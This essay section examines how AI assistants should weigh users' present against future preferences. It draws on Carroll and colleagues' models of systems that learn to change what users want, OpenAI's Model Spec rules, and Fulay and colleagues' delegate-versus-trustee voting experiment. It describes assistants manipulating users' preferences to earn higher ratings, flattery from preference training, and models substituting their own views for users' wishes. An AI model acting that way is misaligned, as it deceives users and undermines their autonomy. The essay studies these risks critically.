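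Pettigrew's distinction between temptation and lasting change is more useful here. In his example, he wants to spend five minutes on social media. Once he logs on, he wants to stay for thirty, but after logging off he again thinks five would have been better. An app that cuts him off after five minutes gives him what he wants both before and afterwards. Someone who becomes a parent also acquires new preferences, but these last, and we are much less inclined to side with the old ones. A theory that required people always to stick to the plan that once seemed best would hold them to it for life, and Pettigrew doubts that "the dead hand of the past" should have that much control.

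A cooling-off period can separate these two kinds of change without anyone judging how reflective Alice is. When she gives the first instruction, the assistant could ask how long it should wait if she changes her mind. She might choose thirty minutes for a single order and a day for cancelling the whole arrangement. When she asks for a burger, the assistant reminds her what she agreed to and why, waits thirty minutes, and places the order if she still wants it.

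| Why Alice asks for fast food | Latest instruction wins | More reflective instruction wins | Agreed cooling-off period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A craving that will soon pass | Orders it | Probably refuses | Waits, and she may drop the request |
| She has decided over months that the diet isn't worth it | Orders it | Depends on the assistant's judgement | Orders it after a short wait |
| She made the rule in a panic and now knows better | Orders it | Orders it, if the assistant can tell | Orders it after a short wait |

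The delay would be annoying if Alice were out with friends and the kitchen was about to close. It would be dangerous if she had diabetes and needed sugar quickly, so the arrangement needs an exception for emergencies. The delay also works only if the craving passes before the wait ends. If she wants fast food every evening until midnight, half an hour will achieve little, and she may want to choose a longer period. She may also object to the delay when the time comes. The assistant can reasonably hold her to it anyway, because she chose it and it only makes her wait a short time. That justification weakens as the wait gets longer, and it doesn't cover a delay that the assistant's developer imposed without asking her.

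The same arrangement would suit Ruth, who plans to wait for the better weekend by the sea but wants the earlier one when it arrives. It would also suit the man who told his adviser to run his finances for the good of his whole life, even when he seemed impatient. He can take back that instruction, but the adviser may hold him to any notice period he agreed to.

A cooling-off period would not satisfy the young Russian, because his change of mind will be permanent. He wants to overrule a later self who is thinking clearly and has had years to reconsider. His wife can remind him of what he used to believe and tell him she thinks less of him now. But an assistant that agreed to hold a user to such an instruction forever would be siding with the user's earlier self against the later one, who is the only one still able to give it instructions.

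## What if the assistant changes what the user wants?

Alice changed her own mind about fast food, but an assistant could have changed it for her, for instance by soothing her worries about her health until she stopped caring about the diet. She would then have been satisfied with her burgers. An assistant that talks to someone every day will probably cause some of the changes in what they want. If its developers train it to satisfy the user, it may do best by making the user easier to satisfy.

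### When the standard can move

Engineers often describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. At each step t, the system is in a situation sₜ and takes an action aₜ, which leads to a new situation sₜ₊₁. A reward function R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) scores the step. The aim is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that gives the highest expected total score over H steps, where H is called the horizon.

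This description uses the same reward function from beginning to end. Carroll and colleagues add a second changing quantity, θₜ, which stands for the user's state of mind at step t. It covers whatever affects how the user would rate an action, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state of mind θ has its own reward function R_θ. The rule for what happens next becomes

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

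The probability of each new situation and each new state of the user's mind depends on the present ones and on the assistant's action. So an action can change both the world and the standard by which the user judges it.

We can use any of the standards to rate every step, including steps at which the user has a different standard. A policy is optimal for a standard θ if it has the highest expected total rating when we use R_θ for every step. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal for every standard the user could come to have. In such a case, "the best policy" is undefined until someone decides which standard to use for each step.

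### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob's assistant can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, but he returns to his ordinary outlook as soon as the assistant stops. His ratings for one step are as follows.

| | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob's ordinary standard** | 10 | −100 |
| **Bob's standard as a conspiracy theorist** | −100 | 100 |

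By his ordinary standard, Bob never wants to see this material, even when he has become a conspiracy theorist. By his new standard, he always wants to see it, even when he has stopped believing it. No policy is best by both standards, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the developers train the assistant to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings, where he rates each step by the standard he holds at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. They think recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over many steps come close to it, because clicks reflect what users want when they click. Bob starts with his ordinary outlook, so his first rating of a conspiracy theory is −100 and every later one is 100.

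| Horizon | Total if the assistant never shows them | Total if it always shows them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

If the assistant plans more than two steps ahead, it changes what Bob wants, even though it judges his wants correctly at every step. It counts his objection once and his new enthusiasm at every remaining step.

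One might reply that −100 is not low enough. If Bob minds spending years as a conspiracy theorist, his first rating should be lower the longer the horizon is. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings to match, and neither Bob has any reason to stop. Adding the ratings also assumes that both Bobs use the same scale, which Baumann questioned in discussing Simone's choice about having a child.

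### Longer and shorter horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that extends Bob's arithmetic to a wider class of cases. Suppose a user can have only two standards and nothing happens by chance. The user switches to the new standard only if the assistant takes a particular action, and can never switch back. Suppose also that the user's long-run average rating per step could be higher after the switch than under any policy that avoids it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward will make the user switch.

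This is because the loss from changing someone is limited, while the gain repeats at every step. Bob isn't strictly covered, because he can recover, but the same arithmetic applies. Compared with doing nothing, converting him loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each later step, so two later steps are enough to make up the loss.

The theorem shows that the user's ratings are higher, not that the user is better off. It also gives no general figure for how long "long enough" is. A system that plans only for a ten-minute session may have no incentive to change the user.

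Keeping horizons short rules out kinds of influence that take many steps and leaves less time for influence to become worthwhile, but it can also hide harm. A headline that promises more than the article delivers gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose that headline. A longer horizon may prevent this, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also make it worthwhile to get the user addicted. In one constructed example, influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

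It also isn't always clear how far ahead a system plans. A video service may choose one video at a time, but base each choice on a prediction of how long the whole session will last. Carroll and colleagues show that if the service keeps retraining on its own results and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up behaving like a system that plans the whole session.

### Eight objectives

Since no horizon removes the problem, Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose ratings count. A second example, adapted from Parfit, helps show how the rules differ. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would dislike the life.

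The table's third column gives the nearest idea from the debates about prudence and changing values. The last two columns give the policy each rule favours if Bob starts with his ordinary outlook and the horizon is longer than two steps.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Nearest philosophical idea | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each step | Neutrality between the desires of different times | Convert him | Leave him alone |
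| Final reward | The user's at the end | Being glad afterwards | Convert him | Urge him to write until the last step |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Present aims, frozen on the first day | Leave him alone | Urge him to write |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the user would have given at each step without the assistant | The aims a person would have had anyway | Leave him alone | Urge him to write |
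| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each step, but the assistant may not alter how the user's standards develop | Neutrality with a ban on influence | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, ignoring all later steps | Immediate wants | Leave him alone | Urge him to write |
| Privileged reward | Those of one standard chosen by the designer | A fixed theory of what is good for people | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard |
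| Pareto unambiguous desirability | Those of every standard the user could come to have | Approval by every possible self | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Only the two strictest rules on influence protect both men regardless of the designer's values, and they do so by having the assistant do nothing.

Existing training methods don't fit neatly into one row. Chatbot developers commonly have people compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that people prefer. If each word counts as a step, this resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them, which may be one reason chatbots flatter. It resembles myopic reward if each whole answer counts as a step.

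### How well do the philosophical positions match?

Carroll and colleagues suggest that maximising initial reward is broadly equivalent to Parfit's present-aim theory. The two match on the first day but less well after that, because on the present-aim theory a person's reasons change when their wants do, while an assistant that maximises initial reward keeps serving the original wants. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist and later recovered by chance, the assistant would turn him back into one. This is closer to what the young Russian nobleman asked of his wife than to serving Bob's present aims.

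They add that the match may require the assistant to re-plan at every step, using the standard the user has by then. That is much closer to the present-aim theory. Such an assistant would urge Derek to write for as long as he wanted to be a poet, and would stop once he disliked it. It would still have led him into a life he dislikes, but it would have done so because he wanted to be a poet.

Myopic reward serves a user's immediate wants, but not all of their present aims. An assistant that ignores every later step can't act on a present aim such as saving for a pension.

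Real-time reward comes closest to temporal neutrality, at least about desires. It gives every step equal weight and, like Heathwood's rule for the birthday party, judges each outcome by what the person wants when it happens. It therefore ignores most of what Bob wants at the start. His wish not to see conspiracy theories *later* stops counting once he no longer has it. On Pettigrew's weighted average, Bob's present self would rate the later steps too, and ten steps of conspiracy theories would be worse than none unless the converted Bob had more than 55 per cent of the weight.

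Temporal neutrality is only the view that timing doesn't matter, so it isn't by itself a reason to convert Bob. The problem arises when we combine it with the view that a person's good consists in getting what they want, and then let the assistant choose what they want. If true beliefs and friendships are good for Bob whether or not he values them, becoming a conspiracy theorist could make him worse off at every step. In that case, a temporally neutral assistant wouldn't convert him.

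This also explains why the self-interest theory has no obvious place in the table. Carroll and colleagues say that "what is best in the long run" is not specific enough to match to an objective. Privileged reward could express the theory, since it would rate every part of the life by one standard, but someone would first have to supply the correct theory of well-being.

In another example from the same paper, being left alone is worth 5 per step by the user's first standard, and being influenced is worth 0. By the standard that the influence produces, the figures are 25 and 20. Being left alone is better by both standards. Yet over ten steps, leaving the user alone gives a real-time total of 50, while influencing them for nine steps and stopping at the last gives 185.

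Carroll and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt real-time reward, because the assistant overrides a choice that all of the person's selves agree on. Bykvist would presumably see it differently. He thinks one life can be better for someone than another even if they would prefer the other whichever they led, and here the influenced user likes their life far more. If the two sets of ratings share a scale, an assistant acting out of care has a reason to influence this user. The user never asks to be influenced, though, so an assistant acting on the user's authority has no reason to do it.

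### Changes that every self would accept

The last objective in the table tries to avoid choosing between selves. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ the user could come to have

where EU_θ is the expected total when θ's standard rates every step. In other words, no possible self would rather that the assistant had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the assistant must choose one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. It never has to compare one self's scores with another's.

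Carroll and colleagues give an example in which this permits the assistant to act. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Whichever career Taylor chose, Taylor would later be glad to have chosen it over the other. But every possible Taylor thinks staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career.

The criterion is usually much stricter. Ordinary Bob would rather the assistant did nothing than show him even one conspiracy theory, so doing nothing is its only permitted option. The criterion can also rule out teaching and therapy, which are meant to change people, because a single possible self can veto a change that all the others welcome, even if nobody should listen to that self. Suppose Bob's assistant could also teach him to check sources. A Bob converted to conspiracy theories could veto this if he would hate it, although that Bob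 will exist only if the assistant misbehaves.

The criterion can also be too permissive. In Pettigrew's *Unhappy Parent*, both selves slightly prefer parenthood, so a nudge towards adoption passes. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the criterion even requires the nudge. Carroll and colleagues describe their criterion as a generalisation of Pettigrew's test for nudges, but his test uses global utilities, which rule out the nudge in this case.

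Doing nothing is also hard to define. For a social media feed, researchers have used posts in date order, random recommendations or no platform at all as the baseline. A chatbot asked for advice has no obvious equivalent, because silence could affect the user too.

### Norms that fit the assistant's role

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would give her energy. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't welcome it.

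Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same ratings as Bob. Any rule that uses only the ratings must therefore treat the two alike, so a rule that leaves Bob alone also leaves Diana on the sofa. Many people would firmly object to converting Bob but would at least hesitate over Diana, and the ratings can't justify that difference.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant would then aim to be a good assistant rather than to maximise the satisfaction of its user's preferences.

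Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that satisfying preferences works well enough for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how to trade price against quality. Over longer periods, preferences change. If they change only because someone has learned more, an assistant can aim at what the person would want if well informed. But sometimes a person's informed preferences change too, through drift, deliberate effort or a transformative experience, and the new ones are no more rational than the old. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that adding up a person's preferences at different times solves this problem. Someone would have to set the weights, and the sum would leave out what Korsgaard called the practical unity of a person's life.

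The proposal handles the cases of Bob and Diana better than any of the eight objectives does. A personal trainer like Diana's is supposed to prod people who don't feel like exercising, but drawing readers into conspiracy theories isn't part of a librarian's or news editor's job, however much the readers come to enjoy it.

But roles give less guidance when one system fills many of them. A general-purpose assistant might be both a trainer and a financial adviser, and users may disagree about how pushy it should be in either role. A norm such as "ask before trying to change a habit" would help, because users could tell the assistant in advance what they want from it. But if Mina says only "do whatever you think is sensible", the norm wouldn't settle how much weight her adviser should give to her interests in old age. The people who negotiate the adviser's role would have to decide that, and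 they would face the same arguments about discounting and changing values.

### Limits on how preferences form

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) claim that an assistant can't avoid influencing what users want, because people form their preferences partly through what they do, the tools they use and the way others put questions to them. They therefore want developers to govern how an assistant affects users' preferences as they form, and they criticise Carroll and colleagues' criterion for tending to recommend inaction.

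Their claim that doing nothing always meets that criterion is slightly unfair. Doing nothing always passes the first part, but in Taylor's case it fails the second, because every self prefers either career to staying stuck. Their broader complaint still seems right, since cases like Taylor's are probably unusual.

In their own model, the assistant tries to increase the user's well-being over time, which includes both flourishing and having one's preferences satisfied. Five constraints limit how it may do so. Applying them to Bob gives mixed results.

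| Constraint | What it requires | Would it protect Bob? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the user's immediate wants, goals, identity and values stays below a limit | Perhaps not, if he becomes a wholehearted believer |
| Reflective endorsement | The user, looking back at the end, doesn't reject what happened | No, because the converted Bob approves |
| Bounded influence | The user's preferences don't move too far or too fast, compared with a baseline | Yes, if the limits are tight |
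| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape the user's preferences don't grow, on average | Yes, if the theories are false and he believes them |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the assistant is of what the user wants, the more it keeps the user's options open | Perhaps, if conversion would narrow his options |

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because the assistant can turn the user into someone who endorses the change. Epistemic integrity best explains what is wrong in Bob's case, but it doesn't rule out changes in values that involve no factual error, like those of the person in *Happy Parent*. The remaining option, bounded influence, would treat sudden changes for the better and for the worse alike.

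Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch and leave open how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, where to set the limits, and what baseline to use. They suggest that in education, a human tutor might be a more useful baseline than no teaching at all. They also think the demands on a system should grow with its influence, so a simpler model of what the user wants could be enough for a tool that someone uses briefly.

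Some of their evidence that influence is already happening comes from social media experiments. In one, with 689,003 Facebook users, changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. These experiments support the claim that platforms affect people, but they didn't measure whether a system had learned to change its users because changed users rated it more highly, as Bob's assistant has.

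### Has the user changed, or just answered differently?

Every objective in the table, and most of Kanwal and Tran's constraints, require the assistant to know the user's standards and how they develop. Carroll and colleagues assume this knowledge to show that the problem would remain even with it. In practice, an assistant has to infer a change of values from changes in what people say and do.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how steady people's moral choices are when no assistant is trying to influence them. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants and alcohol use before diagnosis. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and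 the position of the patients shuffled.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three valid sessions, spread over up to two weeks. On average they changed their answers to repeated comparisons between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers most often when some facts favoured one option and some favoured the other. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The models from two sessions tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

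Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on both measures. This gave 147 people who were stable in both their answers and their fitted models, 153 who were unstable in both, and 104 who were mixed. Neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled choices, the gap was 5 points. Among unstable participants, networks trained on one session also tended to get worse over time, and the decline was clear in three of the four sessions tested.

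Some of the gap in accuracy is expected, because someone who answers the same question in two ways is hard to predict even if their values never change. The decline over time is better evidence of a real change. The participants were also making snap judgements about strangers' kidneys rather than choices about their own lives, and two weeks is a short time for anyone's values to develop.

The study shows most clearly how hard it is to tell one kind of change from another. The stable participants gradually relied on fewer facts. An assistant should follow their later choices if they had worked out what mattered to them, but they may just have got tired, which would make their earlier choices a better guide. The choices fit both explanations, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

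An assistant in conversation with a user can do that. When Bob starts asking for conspiracy theories, it can ask him what changed his mind and check its records of what it has been showing him. But asking also influences the user. Kanwal and Tran point to experiments in which people viewed the same medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survived than when told how many died. An assistant that asks Mina whether she wants to "enjoy her savings" may therefore get a different answer from one that asks whether she wants to "use them up".

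## What do AI developers ask of assistants, and how do the systems behave?

Companies that build general-purpose assistants can't negotiate a separate role with every user, so they write default rules. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) includes many sample requests with good and bad answers, which show how the company handled conflicts between what users want today and what is good for them later. OpenAI has since updated it more than once, and in October 2026 reorganised the rules around a few general values.

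### Who has the last word

OpenAI's 2025 rules give every instruction a level of authority. The company's own fixed rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and users can change them just by making a different preference clear. OpenAI put as many rules as possible at this lowest level, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

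If a user gives two conflicting instructions, the later one replaces the earlier one. Taken literally, this rule means the assistant orders Alice's burger, though it may first remind her that she asked it to refuse unhealthy food. Her earlier instruction could also be lost by accident, because ChatGPT drops part of a conversation that grows too long and keeps the newest and most relevant material.

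Developers who build products on an AI model can put a user's long-term interests first even when the user objects. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that gives hints but never full solutions. A school pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, and OpenAI wants the tutor to keep giving hints. The pupil's education takes priority here only because the developer's instructions outrank the pupil's. Another developer could use the same model to build a product that gives full solutions.

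The rules are strictest when an assistant acts on its own, for example by booking travel or moving money. It must first agree with the user on what it may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop and ask. It must then keep to those limits, even if breaking them would be better for the user. If Mina had authorised an AI adviser only to pay her bills, it could suggest moving her savings into a pension, but it would need her permission to do so.

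OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company ranks authority so highly because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. If OpenAI trained models to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason for an assistant not to overrule Mina, but a weaker reason not to advise her, since she can ignore advice.

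### Goals the user may have forgotten

In its 2025 rules, OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who may politely object when a request seems to go against the user's best interests, but who respects the user's final decision. Under these rules, the assistant should also briefly mention it if a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals.

In the main example, a user who is tired of missing out on promotions plans to quit the next day and asks for help with a resignation letter. The user has previously told the assistant that saving for a home and having a stable income are top priorities. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant writes the letter straight away. It wants the assistant to first bring up these priorities, warn that quitting without another income could delay the down payment, and suggest alternatives.

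The assistant's reason for the reminder about the home comes from something the user wanted, though it looks like concern for the user's whole life. If the user still wants the home, the reminder serves their present aims, which include wants about the future. If they have given up on it, the reminder serves an aim they used to have. The phrase "long-term goals" could also cover what the user will want in ten years, which may be something else.

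The assistant only has to point out the conflict between relief tomorrow and a house in five years, much as Mill would stop a man at a damaged bridge to check that he knows about the danger. It doesn't have to decide how much one is worth compared with the other, but it still has to decide which conflicts to mention. It would rarely find anything worth raising if it gave the future little weight, and might object to every late night and takeaway if it gave every year equal weight. OpenAI rules out nagging but doesn't set a threshold for when to raise a conflict.

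When users haven't stated any goals, OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that their long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. A user who only wants entertainment therefore has to make that clear. These assumptions are guesses about what users want, but they closely resemble a list of things that are good for people.

More generally, the assistant should assume that a user's goals resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being". For Mina's savings, "average" and "reasonable" may imply different goals, because the average person probably has some near bias and philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable person would.

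Mina might not get a recommendation. On financial questions, OpenAI wants the assistant to provide information and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In its sample answer to a user who asks whether to buy one company's shares, the assistant declines to give direct advice, says that index funds suit most people's goals better, and offers to set out the case for and against the shares. An assistant that treated Mina the same way would explain the trade-off between her youth and her old age and ask which mattered more to her.

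Suppose Mina replies, "Do whatever you think is sensible," and gives the assistant access to her account. When a user's goals are unclear, the assistant should avoid losses it can't reverse. This favours keeping the money, because Mina can spend it later but can't get it back once it's spent. But she also can't go back and travel at 25. A rule meant only to prevent irreversible losses could therefore end up favouring her later years.

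### Limits that users can't waive

Some of the 2025 rules protect users whatever they ask for. OpenAI's assistant may not form a relationship with a user that undermines their "capacity or desire" for meaningful relationships with other people. A lonely user might enjoy an exclusive romance with a chatbot and become content without friends. An assistant that maximised the user's ratings at each moment could have a reason to encourage this. OpenAI's rule protects the desire for human company as well as the ability to find it, so it forbids such a relationship even if the user would later approve.

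OpenAI doesn't forbid all attachment. When a user admits to romantic feelings for the assistant, OpenAI's sample answer is that this is okay as long as the feelings don't harm the user's relationships or make them withdraw from what matters in life. The rule allows for comfort now but includes no guidance on how an assistant should notice that a year of enjoyable conversations has begun to replace a user's social life.

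Another fixed rule concerns mania. A user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to "universal truths" and asks for the cheapest flights to Iceland the next day. OpenAI wants the assistant to suggest resting and talking to a professional or someone they trust, and it treats a cheerful list of flights as a violation. Many of the people with bipolar disorder whom Gergel and colleagues surveyed would probably welcome this. But unlike people who write self-binding directives, this user hasn't chosen in advance when others should stop listening to them. As with Alice's burger, though, the interference is small, because the user can find flights on another website.

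OpenAI's Model Spec has had separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 since December 2025. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI justifies them by teenagers' different developmental needs. Limiting present wishes is easier to defend for teenagers than for adults, since most people already accept that adults may sometimes overrule a 13-year-old for the sake of the adult the child will become.

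OpenAI's 2025 rules usually leave large decisions to adult users. If a user asks whether to break up with a partner, the assistant should help them think about what has changed, and a plain "yes" counts as a violation. This protects the user's autonomy, though it may frustrate someone who has thought about the decision for months and wants an opinion.

### Flattery and time spent

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive him. Reassurance would make him feel better now, but the assistant must not claim to be sure that she will. OpenAI's default rules forbid both telling white lies and withholding facts that would materially change the user's understanding. The doctor who told the widow that her husband had died instantly would have broken these rules.

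A related rule forbids flattery. When users ask for feedback on their work, OpenAI wants the assistant to be a "firm sounding board" rather than hand out praise. Users can override both rules, but only explicitly. The assistant can offer only encouragement if a user asks for that, but it should still point out flaws to someone who merely seems to enjoy praise. This is a sensible way to respect present aims, because it doesn't treat a user's enjoyment of praise as a request for it.

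The 2025 version also includes a guideline on warmth, meant to leave users "feeling energized, inspired, and maybe even smiling". It comes closest to serving a user's present well-being. It ranks below the rules on honesty and flattery, so the assistant should put candour before cheerfulness when they conflict.

OpenAI wants the assistant's follow-up questions to make its answers more useful, not merely prolong the conversation, but it also wants the assistant not to try to end a conversation before the user does. An assistant that followed both instructions would not help Pettigrew's social media user, who planned to spend five minutes online but wanted thirty once he had started.

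In March 2026 OpenAI described a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Pettigrew's user would approve of the extra twenty-five minutes while they lasted, but not before or after. Whether those minutes are "non-beneficial", and so covered by the commitment, depends on which of the user's judgements counts.

| Rule in the October 2025 version | Nearest of the four targets | What it leaves open |
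|---|---|---|
| Later instructions replace earlier ones | What the user wants now | Whether users can ever bind their later selves |
| Mention conflicts with long-term goals | What the user wants now, including for later | Which conflicts to mention, and what to do when goals change |
| Assume that users value learning and truth | Well-being over a whole life, expressed as a guess about wants | How much learning matters compared with ease today |
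| Protect users' human relationships | Well-being over a whole life | When comfort from a chatbot becomes harmful |
| Leave users energised and smiling | Well-being now | How to weigh a good mood against advice that would spoil it |

None of these rules clearly tells the assistant to count wishes the user doesn't have yet. That makes sense for an assistant whose authority comes from the user's instructions, but it means the assistant considers what Mina will want at 75 only if she cares about her older self when she is 25, or if the assistant thinks her old age matters to her well-being.

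### The 2026 revision

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI removed much of the detailed guidance on style and organised the new version around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

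The new emphasis on agency could justify sometimes resisting immediate requests. A student who always asks for finished essays gets what they want each time but may become less able to write one. Whether the assistant should mention this, give hints or just write the essay depends on how much weight it should give the student's later abilities, and "agency" alone doesn't settle that. OpenAI describes faithfulness to intent as helping people pursue "what matters to them", which could mean what matters today or what has mattered for years.

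A new part of the document covers how the assistant should use past conversations and memories to infer what a user intends and prefers. Using this history could make cases like the resignation letter more common and harder. In OpenAI's 2025 example, the user's priorities are stated and easy to apply. Suppose instead that the user mentioned a house once, fourteen months ago, and since then has talked only about how miserable work is. The assistant would have to decide whether the house is still a goal. Keswani and colleagues found it hard to distinguish real changes in moral views from noise over two weeks, and an assistant may have years of remarks to interpret. It is probably safest for the assistant to ask the user whether an old remark is still true.

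Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have answers that are right for several reasons, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. This matters here because conflicts between a person's present and future are difficult mainly when different considerations favor different answers.

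### Rules and behaviour

OpenAI doesn't claim that its models fully follow the document, and in its March 2026 account it gives four reasons why they may not. Training can lag behind changes to the rules, it can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with them, and it can't cover every situation that users create. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

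That last problem could easily affect advice about the future. A model might learn to mention savings whenever someone wants to resign, without learning to consider what that person cares about. It would pass a test about resigning, but it might give the same warning to a user who has plenty of money and a new job starting on Monday.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow its Model Spec. The tests cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. OpenAI believes that the results reflect real and broad improvements over successive models, and that a small part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer rules. Such tests can show that a model mentioned the down payment, but not whether the user was better off for hearing about it.

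### An experiment with delegates and trustees

An assistant that stops flattering people needs something other than their approval to guide it, such as its own estimate of what is good for them. In political theory, a delegate does what the people they represent want, while a trustee uses their own judgement about what would be good for those people. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in both roles in *From Delegates to Trustees*.

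The researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans with different backgrounds, incomes and party loyalties. Four models then voted on proposals on each person's behalf. Ten proposals were on contested subjects, such as immigration and a government pension for everyone over 65, and five were on subjects where experts largely agree, such as carbon emissions and fluoride in drinking water. The researchers also gave the models a version of each proposal reworded to mean the opposite.

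As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person at different times, and the researchers used two formulas to turn these estimates into votes.

- **Exponential rule.** The model scores each vote from 0 to 100 for six five-year periods. The formula then discounts these scores exponentially, by a factor of δ for each further period, and adds them up.
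- **Short–long rule.** The model gives each vote one short-term score and one long-term score. The total is w × (short-term score) + (1 − w) × (long-term score), where w is the weight on the short term.

Suppose a model scores "yes" at 40 for the first five years and 60 for each later period, and "no" at 60 for the first five years and 50 for each later period. With δ at 1, "yes" wins by 340 to 310. Lowering δ to 0.5 discounts the later periods without changing the estimates, and "no" then wins by about 108 to 98.

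The researchers first asked each model for its own opinion of every proposal, without mentioning a voter, and they call this opinion the model's default. On the contested proposals, the trustee votes matched the default more often than the delegate votes did.

| Votes on contested proposals that match the model's default | As delegate | As trustee, with heavy weight on the long term |
|---|---|---|
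| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration was 59 per cent among the delegates and 92 per cent among the far-sighted trustees. But on the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet's agreement with its own default fell from 36 to 28 per cent when it acted as a trustee.

Agreement with experts also rose for three of the four models, by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4 for Claude Haiku. Average support for restricting carbon emissions went from 75 per cent to nearly 100. GPT-4o mini became slightly less likely to agree with the experts, mainly because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food depended on the wording. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't capable enough to estimate people's interests consistently.

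### Whose long-term interests?

Every model's default already matched the expert view on all five consensus subjects, so the results don't show that trustees make wiser decisions when experts know the answer and more biased ones when they don't. A trustee that moved towards its default on every subject would also look wise on carbon emissions and biased on immigration. To test whether trustees can find the better answer for themselves, researchers would need proposals on which a model's default and the experts disagree.

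The comparison also changes two things at once, because a delegate predicts what a person wants now, while a far-sighted trustee estimates what is good for that person and gives more weight to later years. In the table of four targets, this is a move from the top left to the bottom right. Fulay and colleagues varied the weight on the future separately and found that increasing it brought the votes closer to the default. But the difference between 57 and 72 per cent doesn't show how much of the change came from giving more weight to later years and how much from replacing the person's wishes with the model's estimate of what is good for them.

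The trustees are also not temporally neutral in the way an adviser might want. With δ at 1, the exponential rule treats all six periods alike, but it stops after thirty years. If Mina were one of the voters, the rule would count nothing after the age of 55. With w at 0, the short–long rule ignores the short term. The published percentages average the two rules.

The change was largest for imaginary voters whose predicted views were furthest from the models' own.

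| Votes on contested proposals that match the model's default | As delegate | As trustee, with full weight on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

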